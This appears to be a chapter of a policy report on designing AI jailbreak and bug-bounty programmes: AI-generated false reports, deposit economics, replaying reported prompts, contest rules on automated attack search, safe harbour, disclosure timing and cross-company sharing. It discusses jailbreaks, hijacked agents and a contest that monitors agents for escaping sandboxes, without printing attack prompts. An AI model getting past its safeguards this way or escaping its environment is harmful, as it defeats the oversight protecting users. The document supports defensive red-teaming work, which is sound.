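High rewards also attract people who have found nothing. Suppose Eli has a language model write plausible reports for $0.50 each, and the host accepts 1% of them and pays $250 for each of those. A hundred reports cost Eli $50 and earn him $250 on average. If each report takes an hour to check and staff time costs $80 an hour, the host spends $8,000 on triage and learns of one flaw on average.

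Eli profits if more than one report in 500 succeeds. With a $25,000 reward, one in 50,000 would be enough. He has no reason to check which of his reports are true, because the host does that at its own expense.

### What happened at curl

The best public record of this problem comes from curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, reports that the project opened its bounty in April 2019 and paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In earlier years, more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability, but from 2025 fewer than 5% did. Some reports were obviously made up by AI, and Stenberg suspected that AI tools had misled the people who submitted many of the others.

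*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes a seven-person security team that received three or four reports a week. Assessing each report took from hours to several days and usually involved several people. If three people each spent two hours on a report, the team would spend 40 hours on triage per real vulnerability when 15% of reports are real, and 120 hours when 5% are.

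The curl project stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive for inventing flaws. Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the problem, but Ruby, Node and Rails also paid bounties, and HackerOne's figures show that their report volumes stayed flat or fell slightly over the same year. The curl project also left HackerOne for GitHub, but found GitHub's reporting tools inadequate and returned on 1 March, still without rewards (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*).

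| Period | Reports to curl | Share that described a real vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025, with a bounty | Less than half the 2025 rate | Above 15% |
| 2025, with a bounty | 3–4 a week in September | Below 5% |
| March and April 2026, no bounty | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| November 2026, one batch from Anthropic's scanner | 45 at once | 11% |

The number of reports rose after the project ended its bounty. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg reports that almost everyone now used AI to some degree and that most of the reports were very good. When someone asked why quality had improved so suddenly, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, credited changes in the tools rather than anything the project had done. Ending the bounty may have driven some weak reporters away, but better tools arrived at about the same time, so the two effects can't be separated using these figures.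 Still, a host can't count on ending rewards to reduce the number of reports.

The new problem for curl was too many reports of real flaws. At 3.5 reports a week, with 5% confirmed, it would find about 9 vulnerabilities a year. At twice that volume, with 15.5% confirmed, it would find about 56. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that curl had already confirmed 81 by November 2026.

The maintainers first responded by accepting no vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg (2026) called this break possibly the project's best decision in a long while in *What the bliss taught us*. From 26 October, the maintainers asked people to file low- and medium-severity reports in public. Stenberg (2026) estimates in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that over 90% of submissions fall below high severity. He concedes that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit these flaws and that each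 report will take as much work as before, but he hopes more people will share the work.

Reports of real but minor bugs can create a lot of work. In the November batch, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for flaws, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs, and found one completely wrong. So 41 reports identified a real problem, and the team had yet to deal with eleven of those bugs when Stenberg wrote about them.

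### Separating false reports from real flaws

Google paused part of its open-source bounty on 1 October 2026. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which it described as invalid, according to ITPro's *Google pauses open source bug bounty scheme over AI slop submissions* (2026). Google had offered between $101 and $7,500 for the product flaws it no longer accepts. In March it had started requiring stronger proof, such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, its automated testing service, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). The later pause suggests that the stricter requirement was not enough.

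Google's statement doesn't make clear how many of the invalid reports were made up. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of the reports curl received described ordinary bugs with no security consequence, and about 15% described vulnerabilities, so more than half identified something real. A host that counted only vulnerabilities as valid would call about 85% of them invalid. An AI bounty host should therefore keep separate counts of reports that don't reproduce, reports that reproduce but fall short of the win condition, and reports that meet it.

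Real flaws have also increased elsewhere. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026) says that Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its March 2026 update and 966 in September's. Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* reports a record 2,000 vulnerabilities in a single Linux kernel release. Automated repair isn't yet reliable enough to handle the extra work. According to TechRadar, security researchers at 1Password found that 49.3% of AI-written patches left at least one way to exploit the original flaw.

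A host can fight false reports by making them easier to reject or more expensive to send. Neither helps much when the reports are true, so the host then has to decide which flaws it can afford to pay for. Google's Android and Chrome programmes now prioritise kinds of flaw that are harder for AI tools to find, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million*. Google cut some individual rewards but expected to pay more in total than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025, SecurityWeek reports.

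An AI host could do the same by paying less for narrow jailbreaks that tools find easily. It could also ask each finder to submit only their five best findings each month. If it still needs to pause submissions, it should keep accepting reports of the most dangerous flaws. Google similarly kept accepting reports of supply-chain attacks, in which someone tampers with software before it reaches its users.

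### How large a deposit would have to be

A refundable deposit would make Eli bear part of the cost of failure. He pays D with each report and gets it back if the host accepts the report. Let p be the chance of acceptance, R the reward and c the cost of writing and filing the report. Eli always spends c, earns R with probability p and loses D with probability 1 − p, so his average profit per report is

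pR − c − (1 − p)D

Mass reporting loses money when this is below zero, which means that

D > (pR − c) / (1 − p)

With p = 1%, R = $250 and c = $0.50, the deposit must exceed $2.00 / 0.99, or about $2. With p = 0.1%, R = $25,000 and the same c, it must exceed $24.50 / 0.999, or about $25.

| Chance of acceptance | Deposit for a $250 reward | Deposit for a $25,000 reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None, since reports already lose money | $25 |
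| 1% | $2 | $252 |
| 15% | $44 | $4,411 |

The deposit needed depends heavily on how often the host accepts bad reports. If an automated grader wrongly passes 1% of Eli's reports and nobody checks them before payment, a $25,000 programme needs a $252 deposit. If a second check cuts that to 0.1%, $25 is enough. In the bottom row, where reports succeed about as often as curl's did in spring 2026, only a huge deposit would deter people from submitting. The host shouldn't want to deter them, because about one report in seven is real.

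A modest deposit costs an honest finder little. If Ana's report has a 90% chance of acceptance, a $25 deposit costs her $2.50 on average, compared with an average reward of $22,500. If the host wrongly rejected 40% of valid reports, the deposit would cost her $10 on average and she would lose an average of $10,000 in rewards, so better grading would help her far more than a smaller deposit.

The practical obstacles are more serious. Stenberg decided against an entry fee for curl because international payments are complicated, disputes and refunds create work, and a fee would keep out some people with real findings. A refundable deposit has the same drawbacks. The host could waive the deposit for people who give up the reward, and Eli would then have nothing to gain by skipping it. But judging by curl, an unpaid channel can still receive a large number of reports.

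The host must also decide whether to return deposits on duplicates. If 35% of honest reports are duplicates and the host keeps those deposits, Ana loses another $8.75 per report on average through no fault of her own. But returning them helps Eli, who could file jailbreaks copied from the internet and get his money back. If half of his reports were refunded as duplicates, the $25 deposit would have to rise to about $49 to deter him.

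Keeping forfeited deposits gives the host a reason to reject reports. A thousand rejections at $25 each would bring in $25,000, in addition to any rewards the host avoided paying. The host could remove this incentive by giving forfeited deposits to a charity chosen in advance, and it should return the deposit whenever a finder wins an appeal.

A deposit of this size removes Eli's profit but doesn't cover the $80 the host spends checking his report. Schechter had earlier proposed charging testers the full cost of processing their reports. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) objects that this would prevent many people from reporting.

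A deposit also won't stop someone who sincerely believes a false report. If an AI tool has convinced Ben that he has an even chance of winning $25,000, he will risk a $25 deposit. He may become more careful after losing several deposits, but the host will have checked several bad reports by then.

### Why finders leave the checking to the host

Laszka and colleagues model this problem as a choice between searching and checking. A finder who searches for t hours turns up N suspected flaws, of which a fraction φ are real. The finder then spends v hours checking K of them, discards the false ones and reports everything else. The host therefore receives φN valid reports and (1 − φ)(N − K) invalid ones. If b is the bounty and w is the value of an hour, the finder's payoff is

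bφN − w(t + v)

More checking increases v but does not increase the rewards, so the finder does best by not checking at all. If two of Ana's ten suspected jailbreaks are real, she earns two rewards whether she tests all ten herself or sends them straight to the host.

Laszka and colleagues use a model to compare three remedies. An accuracy threshold admits only finders with a high enough share of valid reports. A rate limit caps how many reports each person can send. The third, which they call a validation reward, deducts a fixed amount for each invalid report, in effect a deposit the finder forfeits.

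In the numerical example, 20% of suspected flaws are real, a valid report is worth 10 units to the host, and processing any report costs 1 unit. The table shows the improvement in the host's net benefit over having no policy. The second column adds finders who are slower at checking.

| Policy | All finders check equally well | Some finders check more slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy threshold | 70% | 31% |
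| Rate limit | 55% | 13% |
| Deduction for invalid reports | 69% | 52% |

The deduction works best with a mixed group of finders because each can decide how much checking is worthwhile. A threshold requires the same accuracy from everyone, including people who take longer to check. The rate limit is easy to set badly, and one that is too strict leaves the host worse off than no limit. When the bounty is low, none of the policies helps, and the stricter ones may drive people away.

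Deductions encourage reporters like Eli to check their ideas before filing. Suppose he pays $0.50 for each jailbreak idea and could test each one himself for $1. Without a deposit, filing 100 untested ideas earns him $200 after costs, while testing them first and filing only the one that works earns $100. With a $2 deposit, filing the untested batch earns $2, so he is better off testing. The host then receives one report instead of 100 and still learns about the flaw.

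These results come from chosen numbers rather than measurements of real finders, and the model assumes that hosts judge reports correctly and that people can't start again under another name. The results have some practical support, as HackerOne reported that the share of invalid submissions fell from 54% to around 25% after it introduced accuracy thresholds and rate limits. But that was about a decade ago and is a simple before-and-after comparison. More recently, Stenberg found that HackerOne's reputation system and settings could not protect curl.

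### Which remedies a new account defeats

A reputation threshold works only if a bad record follows the person who earned it. If Eli can file one report from every new account, he can abandon each account after a rejection. With a $25,000 reward and a 0.1% chance of acceptance, this is unprofitable only if a new account costs him more than $24.50. If each account could file five reports, it would have to cost more than $122.50. An email address costs far less. The host can prevent this by requiring an established record before anyone files.

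Penalties have a similar weakness. Code4rena gives no award for low-quality reports and counts them against the finder's record. After repeated offences, a judge can invalidate all of that finder's reports in the contest. Ana could protect her earnings by filing her strong reports from one account and her doubtful ones from another. Stenberg's project banned and publicly ridiculed people who sent AI-generated nonsense, but it kept receiving such reports.

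Requiring evidence works however many accounts someone has. But a language model can produce pages of convincing explanation, so the host should ask for evidence that is hard to fake and quick to check. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (2026) quotes Google's new preference for concise reports containing only a way to reproduce the bug and the files needed to validate it. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* asks people not to paste in long AI-generated explanations.

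An AI host has better evidence than most software projects, because finders test on its systems. It can ask finders for the identifier of the conversation in which the jailbreak worked and look it up in its own logs. An invented transcript will have no matching record. The logs also show the exact prompt and model version, so the host does not have to rely on the finder's account.

The host can then replay the prompt automatically before anyone reads the report. Stenberg says proposed code changes cause curl less trouble than vulnerability reports because people needn't look at a change until it has passed about 200 automated jobs. The host can screen jailbreak reports similarly, with a short first test on one question. This can remove most false claims before the host pays for a full test of, say, forty runs on each of five questions.

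Suppose 1,000 reports arrive and 990 describe prompts that never work. Testing those 990 in full would generate 198,000 answers and cost $3,960 at two cents an answer. Running one question twenty times for each report would generate 19,800 answers and cost $396. A technique that works 20% of the time has a 1.2% chance of failing all twenty runs, so the host would lose few real findings.

Replaying a reported attack doesn't correct a grader that mistakes harmless answers for dangerous ones, and an attack on an agent may work again only with the same website and tools. The host should also isolate the replay system, since a report may contain instructions aimed at the software that processes it.

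| Remedy | Main burden on honest finders | Can someone escape it with a new account? |
|---|---|---|
| Refundable deposit | Making a payment, and losing it after a wrong rejection | No, because every report needs a deposit |
| Reputation threshold | Newcomers struggle to get in | Yes, unless new accounts can't file |
| Submission limit | Productive finders have to wait | Yes |
| Required evidence | Some extra preparation | No |
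| Automatic replay | A small chance that a real technique fails the test | No |
| Bans and lost awards | Severe harm when the host is wrong | Usually, unless the host ties them to payment details |

An AI host should probably start with log checks and replay, which reject false reports with little effort and don't require anyone to pay. For reports that pass replay, it could then limit how many each person can send to human reviewers. A deposit is worth the administrative trouble only if many bad reports still get through.

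### Automated search in contests

Contest organisers have to decide whether people may use programs to look for jailbreaks. In June 2025, Gray Swan's general rules banned automated tools for generating or submitting them. By August, the rules for its weekly Proving Ground let contestants use AI tools to help write an attack, as long as they sent every message by hand. This limits how fast contestants can send attacks without requiring the company to determine who wrote each prompt, which is hard to do.

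Gray Swan's October 2026 rule that a person must direct each AI agent concerns supervision more than authorship. An agent can act on its own, and Gray Swan monitors its simulated environments for signs that one has escaped through an unknown flaw. As Kahn describes it, the rule leaves open whether a contestant may use a separate program to search for attacks.

Automated search can greatly increase the number of duplicate reports. Stenberg noticed that curl had begun receiving duplicates so detailed that he thought people could not have written them unaided. He also describes people who use AI to search for similar mistakes as soon as the project announces a fix, so one published flaw can prompt many overlapping searches.

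Suppose a model has 100 discoverable flaws and 20 people enter a contest. The table shows how the number of duplicates depends on how they search.

| Search method | Reports | Distinct flaws on average | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, two random flaws each | 40 | 33 | 17% |
| Different tools, ten random flaws each | 200 | 88 | 56% |
| The same tool, the same ten flaws each | 200 | 10 | 95% |

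Operators using a variety of tools would find far more flaws than people working by hand, but they would also file more duplicates. If the operators all used identical tools, they would find fewer flaws than people working by hand and file five times as many reports. Identical tools would also make the halving rule unworkable, because 20 operators who reported the same $10,000 flaw would earn about two cents each.

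Contests still have good reasons to allow automation. Real attackers don't have to follow contest rules, so a contest that bans scripts may make a model look safer than it is. A ban is also hard to enforce because participants can paste machine-written prompts into the chat window. And a program that tests thousands of variations can measure how reliable an attack is, which saves the host some work.

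Unlimited automated attempts give contestants more chances to find the grader's mistakes, and they favour people who can afford a lot of computing. They also raise costs for the organiser, who usually pays to run the model being attacked. Scripts would make the results much harder to interpret if the organiser wants to learn how well people can attack a model or to find talented newcomers.

Human review of a tool's findings may solve part of the problem. AISLE (2026), a security company that combines an AI tool with a research team, says in a press release that curl's maintainers judged 28 of its 29 August findings valid, and that 24 of those became published vulnerabilities. Curl confirmed five of the 45 findings that Anthropic's scanner reported in November. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because AISLE searched first and curl had since raised its standard for a vulnerability. But in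 the same release, Stenberg praised both the accuracy of AISLE's findings and the skilled people behind them.

A host could run a separate automated track alongside the manual one. Each operator would get a fixed budget of model queries, replay their own findings and submit perhaps ten, with a named person responsible for them. The host would pay once for each technique from prizes set aside for that track, so that operators with fast scripts could not take money from people working by hand. If several operators used the same public tool, the host could run it before the contest and add its findings to the list of known issues.

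## Permission to test, secrecy and publication

Ana needs the host's permission to look for a jailbreak, whether by hand or with a program, because doing so usually breaks rules that every user has accepted. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids jailbreaking and prompt injection "without prior authorization from Anthropic". Anthropic monitors accounts for breaches, and a finder who asks fifty questions about pathogens will look much like someone who wants the answers. The company can limit, suspend or close accounts.

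Permission to jailbreak may not be enough for a biology bounty, because the policy exempts authorised bug bounties from its rules on breaking into computer systems but not from its rules on weapons. The bounty should therefore state that it allows both jailbreaking and asking the forbidden questions.

### What can happen without permission

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its model copied existing work. The suspensions came without warning or refunds, and blanket bans on payment cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account. The paper withholds details of most other cases to protect the researchers, so outsiders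 can't judge whether those suspensions were reasonable.

A lawsuit is less likely than a ban but would harm the finder far more. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses its computers without authorisation. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows claims against people who get around technical protections on copyrighted works. How these laws apply to attacks on AI models is complicated, but the risk is real. When the New York Times sued OpenAI, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

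The fear of a ban or a lawsuit can change what people study. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they delayed work, chose milder attacks, or showed results only to close contacts. These conversations were informal and included only people who had decided to do the research anyway, so they may understate the deterrent effect.

### What a safe harbour must cover

A safe harbour is a host's promise not to sue or ban people who test its systems within stated rules. Longpre and colleagues proposed both a legal and a technical promise, because a finder who is protected from lawsuits can still lose their account. HackerOne (2026) has since published standard terms for AI research that its customers can adopt.

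| Risk to the finder | 2024 proposal | HackerOne's 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| The host sues | The host promises not to | The same |
| The research breaks the terms of use | The host waives those terms for the research | A limited exemption |
| Someone else sues | The host makes known that the research was in good faith | The host supports the researcher |
| The host closes the account | The host tries to avoid this, hears appeals and restores accounts | HackerOne's announcement does not mention it |

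In return, finders must stay within scope, report promptly and avoid harming users. If they come across someone else's data, they must stop, report it and delete their copies.

These promises give finders little protection if the host alone decides who acted in good faith. In 2024 both Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide this. Under such terms, a host in a dispute with Ana over a $50,000 reward could decide that her testing had been improper. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* says a host should not settle the question alone and cannot withdraw protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree, they should look to established practice. The protection should also cover research done before the finder files a report or accepts any terms. HackerOne lists *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper on disclosing flaws that outsiders find in general-purpose AI, among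 the recommendations it followed.

Adopting the terms doesn't change a programme's scope, so a host can protect jailbreak research without paying for it. OpenAI's older security terms, for example, offered safe harbour for research on model issues that earned no reward. Longpre and colleagues say the company widened its protection after reading a draft of their proposal. Many companies leave the matter unclear. Piao and colleagues classed 115 of their 264 vendors as silent because their policies don't mention AI reports.

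A host can make promises only about its own systems. If Ana tests whether a shop's web page can hijack an agent, the shop hasn't agreed to the test. OpenAI requires some tests that involve outside tools to comply with the terms of the companies that run those tools. A host can avoid the problem by supplying imitation websites for finders to attack.

A host also cannot waive criminal law. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. However, CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* quotes HackerOne's legal chief as saying that this doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. Some images are illegal to generate for any purpose. Only governments can remove these legal risks, and Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* urges policymakers to make a safe harbour a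 top priority.

Attackers may falsely claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection depends on conduct, which a court or reviewer can judge afterwards. That works for lawsuits but less well for decisions about accounts, because the model may have answered a false researcher's questions before anyone reviews their conduct. For dangerous subjects, the host should register the testing account in advance, as Anthropic does when it gives participants a separate route to its model. For less dangerous subjects, the host can rely on appeals. Longpre and colleagues also suggest letting universities and non-profits vouch for researchers. Each organisation would test through its own traceable access keys and be responsible for any misuse.

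### What the private programmes keep secret

The private biology programmes allow participants to test only if they sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic publishes a summary of what its agreement covers. OpenAI's July 2026 announcement says only that participants will sign one.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| That the programme exists, and that you take part | Participants may say so | Not stated |
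| Jailbreaks | Secret without Anthropic's consent | Not stated |
| Jailbreaks the company has fixed | Still secret without its consent | Not stated |
| Test questions, safeguards and models | Secret | Not stated |
| Other participants' names | Secret | Not stated |
| Anything else about the programme | Secret | Not stated |

Anthropic's last category is broad enough to include what Ana earned, why Anthropic rejected her report and how long a fix took. The restrictions also mostly bind participants, while the company may keep and publish whatever they submit, indefinitely and with no further obligation to them.

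Anthropic's responsible disclosure policy for software flaws, as quoted by CyberScoop, supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. This means researchers can expect to write eventually about a hole in Anthropic's website, but they may never be able to write about a universal jailbreak.

### The case for secrecy and the case against

The difference makes sense partly because a biology report can contain dangerous material, and attackers need no special skill to paste its prompt into a chat window. A jailbreak that one company has blocked may still work on another company's model. Publishing the test questions would also force the host to write new ones.

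These reasons apply to the prompts, the answers, the questions and the details of the safeguards, but not to the size of a payment or the date of a decision. If Ana can't disclose those last two, nobody outside can tell whether the host pays what it advertises, labels new reports as duplicates or leaves flaws open for months. Participants can't compare their experiences either, so a host that treated ten of them unfairly could tell each one that their case was unusual.

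Secrecy also leads finders to repeat one another's work, unless the host warns participants about known techniques. A secrecy agreement binds only the people who sign it. Longpre and colleagues note in *FLARE-AI* that many jailbreaks still appear on social media, and Anthropic (2025) invited people who had seen universal jailbreaks for biological threats on public forums to report them.

A narrower agreement would keep the dangerous material secret while letting participants disclose their own payments, the outcome of each report and the relevant dates. It should also let them show everything to an adjudicator. These disclosures would embarrass a host that behaved badly, but it's hard to see how they would help anyone build a weapon.

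### When a finder may publish

Software companies and researchers often agree on a fixed deadline for publishing a flaw. The 2024 proposal would have finders keep it confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and for longer if publication would break the law. Fixing the date in advance pushes the host to act and stops publication from becoming a bargaining tool. OpenAI's 2023 security rules withdrew safe harbour from anyone who used extortion or threats, according to SiliconANGLE (2023), but a finder who publishes on a date both sides accepted months earlier isn't threatening anybody.

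Under the same OpenAI rules, finders had to keep flaws confidential until the company authorised disclosure, which it aimed to do within 90 days. If the company missed that target, finders still had to wait for its permission.

| Rule | When the technique becomes public | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | 90 days after the report | The jailbreak may still work |
| Delayed publication | 90 days after the host declares a fix | The host can wait for ever to declare one |
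| Summary without prompts | Never, though the summary can appear within weeks | Outsiders can't reproduce the result |

A fixed publication deadline is risky for dangerous jailbreaks because many fixes are partial. Suppose that by day 90 the host has cut a technique's success rate from 60% to 5%. If the attempts are independent, someone who tries the published prompt fifty times has a 92% chance of at least one success.

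Delayed publication avoids this if the host is honest about its progress. The rules could guard against endless delay by letting an outside reviewer decide after a year whether the technique is safe to publish. The reviewer should check whether the technique still works on any widely used model, not just the host's.

A summary can give the affected models, the success rates before and after the fix, the payment and the dates. It should describe the technique in more general terms than "a translation trick combined with role-play", which would already give an attacker a place to start. The finder can publish a cryptographic hash of the full report with the summary, so that readers can check that the report hasn't been changed if it is ever released.

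For a hijacked shopping agent, a fixed deadline for publication is probably best, because users can protect themselves once they know about the flaw. For a biology jailbreak, the host should allow a summary soon after its decision but delay publication of the technique. The dangerous answers should stay secret permanently.

Whatever its disclosure rule, the host needs to know whether the finder plans to publish. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that nine had a route to public disclosure. But only Google and the CERT Coordination Center, which helps companies and researchers coordinate the disclosure of software flaws, used forms that asked whether the finder had published or intended to. Organisations that receive reports called this information critical for deciding which to handle first.

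### One jailbreak, three hosts

Secrecy causes the most trouble when a jailbreak works on several companies' models, which is different from the jailbreak being universal. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when their models could plausibly have the same weakness. So the finder has to warn each company.

Suppose Ana's jailbreak works on models from hosts A, B and C, each of which pays $30,000 for a new jailbreak. Showing that it works on each additional model takes her 10 hours, which she values at $800.

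| Arrangement | Ana receives | Who pays | Who warns B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rewards | $90,000 | Each host pays $30,000 | Ana, who earns $30,000 for each warning |
| One shared reward of $30,000 | $30,000 | Each host pays $10,000 | Probably nobody, since the extra tests cost Ana $1,600 and earn nothing |
| A shared reward of $45,000 for proof on all three | $45,000 | Each host pays $15,000 | Ana, who earns $15,000 more for $1,600 of work |
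| A pays and passes the report on | $30,000 | A pays it all, unless B and C contribute | A |

Rival hosts can pay separate rewards without cooperating, and a researcher may file with all three unless the hosts forbid it. Each host also gets something useful for its money. But if Ana sends the same prompt to everyone, the hosts pay $60,000 beyond the first reward for information that host A could have emailed to the others. A combined budget of $360,000 would buy four jailbreaks like Ana's at $90,000 each, or eight at $45,000.

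Sometimes a second full reward is fair. Suppose C has a filter that blocks Ana's original prompt, and she spends another 40 hours finding a way past it. That work costs her $3,200 and reveals a weakness that the original report would not have. C should pay the full $30,000. C can tell the two cases apart by running the original prompt on its own model. If it works, Ana has one finding that she has proved in several places. If it fails and her changes make the attack succeed, she has done separate work.

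C can make that comparison only if it has the original prompt. If every host keeps its reports secret, Ana can change a few sentences and present one finding as three. Suppose the hosts adopt the $45,000 shared reward, require finders to declare when a jailbreak affects more than one of them, and pay only $30,000 in total if they catch a concealed resale. Filing separately earns Ana more on average unless they catch her more than 75% of the time. If they pay nothing after catching her, that threshold falls to 50%.

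A shared reward has practical problems too. Hosts would have to agree on what counts as a jailbreak and how much to pay for one, and their top rewards already differ. Competition lawyers may object to rival companies agreeing on what to pay finders.

Passing reports on is simpler, and the bounty terms of GitHub, the code-hosting company, are a useful model. Before GitHub gives an affected third party any details of a report, it tells the finder and gets the third party's promise not to take legal action. It shares the finder's identity only with written permission. An AI host could adopt these terms and commit to a deadline for passing reports on, such as three days after it confirms the jailbreak. Without a deadline, A might be tempted to fix its own model first and leave its competitors exposed.

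Under its *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, which governs how it reports flaws to other companies, OpenAI generally won't take part in their bug bounties. This keeps a host from reselling reports for a profit, but if B and C get every warning free, they have less reason to run their own bounties. They could each reimburse A $10,000, which would give the same result as a $30,000 shared reward without requiring Ana to test three models.

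Researchers could also exploit the delay before A's warning reaches B. Ana could file with A on Monday and have Ben file the same flaw with B on Tuesday, before the warning arrives. B could prevent this by treating the flaw as known from the date of Ana's report to A, but then someone who found it independently and filed with B on Tuesday would earn nothing, even though B hadn't yet heard of it. It is fairer to count the flaw as known from when B hears of it, and to keep the delay short.

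None of these arrangements helps if Ana has promised to tell nobody. Read literally, Anthropic's terms would require a participant to get Anthropic's consent before warning OpenAI about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic might well consent, but a finder shouldn't have to depend on that while another company's users are at risk. A better agreement would let the finder send the technique privately to any affected developer after giving the host a few days' notice. The test questions and the details of the host's safeguards could stay secret, because the other developer can reproduce the attack on its own model without them.

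### FLARE-AI and shared reporting

A finder who is free to warn everyone still faces a lot of paperwork. The reporting forms that Longpre and colleagues surveyed had between 7 and 53 fields and asked for different information. They propose FLARE-AI, an open-source system that lets someone write one report and send it to several organisations.

On the form, the finder first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the normal process stops and the form directs the finder to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the answers determine which further questions appear. In the core of the report, the finder identifies the system and describes the flaw, its type and its effects. The finder can also add contact details, steps to reproduce the flaw, session identifiers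 for finding the relevant logs, success rates, evidence files and plans for publication.

FLARE-AI then suggests recipients based on the systems named in the report. The finder can choose from dozens of developers, government agencies, incident databases and coordinators such as CERT, or download the file and send it themselves. The file is in a standard machine-readable format, so a recipient can convert it for its own database. Several organisations have committed to connecting their systems to FLARE-AI.

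Matching duplicates across companies is still mostly an idea. If Ana sends one FLARE-AI report to three hosts, the copies are easy to match because they carry the same identifier, but if she writes three separate reports, the identifiers differ. Security researchers who advised the project suggested comparing reports by meaning, because slightly reworded copies could flood it, but Longpre and colleagues report no test of such a feature. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally by default, so a recipient would have to compare them.

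A coordinator could match jailbreak reports across hosts. When the first host confirms a jailbreak, the coordinator would give it a number that other hosts could cite without revealing the technique. Software flaws already get similar numbers. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE numbers, which identify entries in a public list of flaws, to technical security problems that outsiders find in its products. For each later report, the coordinator could use embeddings to find likely matches, then ask the second host to replay the first prompt and say whether it worked.

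Between June and August 2025, the project consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations about the form. Security researchers among them used early versions to report real flaws they had already found, and their complaints led to clearer terms and an "unknown" option for questions they couldn't answer. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases reporting or speeds up triage, which they leave to future work.

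Wide distribution also makes leaks more likely. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak is 3% with three recipients and 26% with thirty. Child-safety experts who advised the project wanted finders to give the sensitive evidence only to the proper authorities and to file a separate report without it. This approach would also suit biology jailbreaks. Ana could send every developer a notice that a jailbreak exists and which models she knows it affects, and give the prompt only to those that confirm they have a secure way to receive it.

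## Judging whether the programme works

The number of reports a host receives and the amount it pays don't show whether the programme made the model safer, though they are the easiest results to announce. Suppose a host receives 50 reports of 40 distinct flaws in its first quarter. In the second, Eli and others start filing copies, and the host receives 150 reports that still describe only 40 flaws. If it pays every account in full, its costs rise with the number of reports. In the third quarter, most finders move to a newer programme and the host hears of only ten flaws, so the model looks safer even though nobody has changed it.

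### Measures that are harder to inflate

Dividing the number of distinct flaws by the hours spent searching corrects for participants losing interest. If they found 40 flaws in 2,000 hours in the first quarter and ten in 500 hours in the third, the rate was 20 flaws per 1,000 hours both times, so the model was no safer in the third quarter. Duplicate reports don't affect the rate if triage groups them correctly.

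Counting the hours is the hard part. For Anthropic's 2024 bounty, Sharma and colleagues estimated them from usage logs. They divided time into equal blocks, counted the blocks in which each participant sent at least one query, and multiplied the total by the length of a block. They chose the block length that best matched the hours 69 participants reported in a survey. Each survey response earned $50 whatever the answer, so nobody could earn more by exaggerating. The estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Even a careful host may therefore know its rate only to within a factor of about two.

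Attempts are easier to count than hours, but some queries have nothing to do with the bounty. Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from accounts that had more than 5% of their queries refused by the safeguards. Including queries from people who used their free access for ordinary work would have made the safeguards look stronger.

| Measure | Calculation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws per 1,000 hours | Distinct flaws ÷ hours of search × 1,000 | An expert's hour counts the same as a beginner's |
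| Share fixed | Flaws that fail a retest after 90 days ÷ all valid flaws at least 90 days old | A host can fix the easy flaws and leave the dangerous ones |
| Time to fix | Median days from report to successful retest, including flaws still open | A partial fix may pass the retest |
| Recurrence | Old techniques that work on a new model ÷ old techniques tested | The result depends on what the archive contains |
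| Missed flaws | Flaws that first appeared outside the programme ÷ all known flaws | The host counts only the attacks it notices |

Time to fix is misleading if the host leaves out open flaws. Suppose a host fixes three flaws after 5, 10 and 15 days, and two others are still open after 100 days. The average for the fixed flaws is 10 days, and it will stay at 10 if the host never fixes the other two. The median for all five is 15 days.

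The host can measure recurrence with the same archive it reruns before each release. If 30 of 200 old techniques work on the new model, the recurrence rate is 15%. 0DIN, which runs a bounty for flaws in generative AI, tests every model against everything that has worked before. It claims that it already had eleven jailbreaks for Anthropic's Fable 5 when someone else's jailbreak made headlines. 0DIN did the counting itself and has an interest in reporting a high number.

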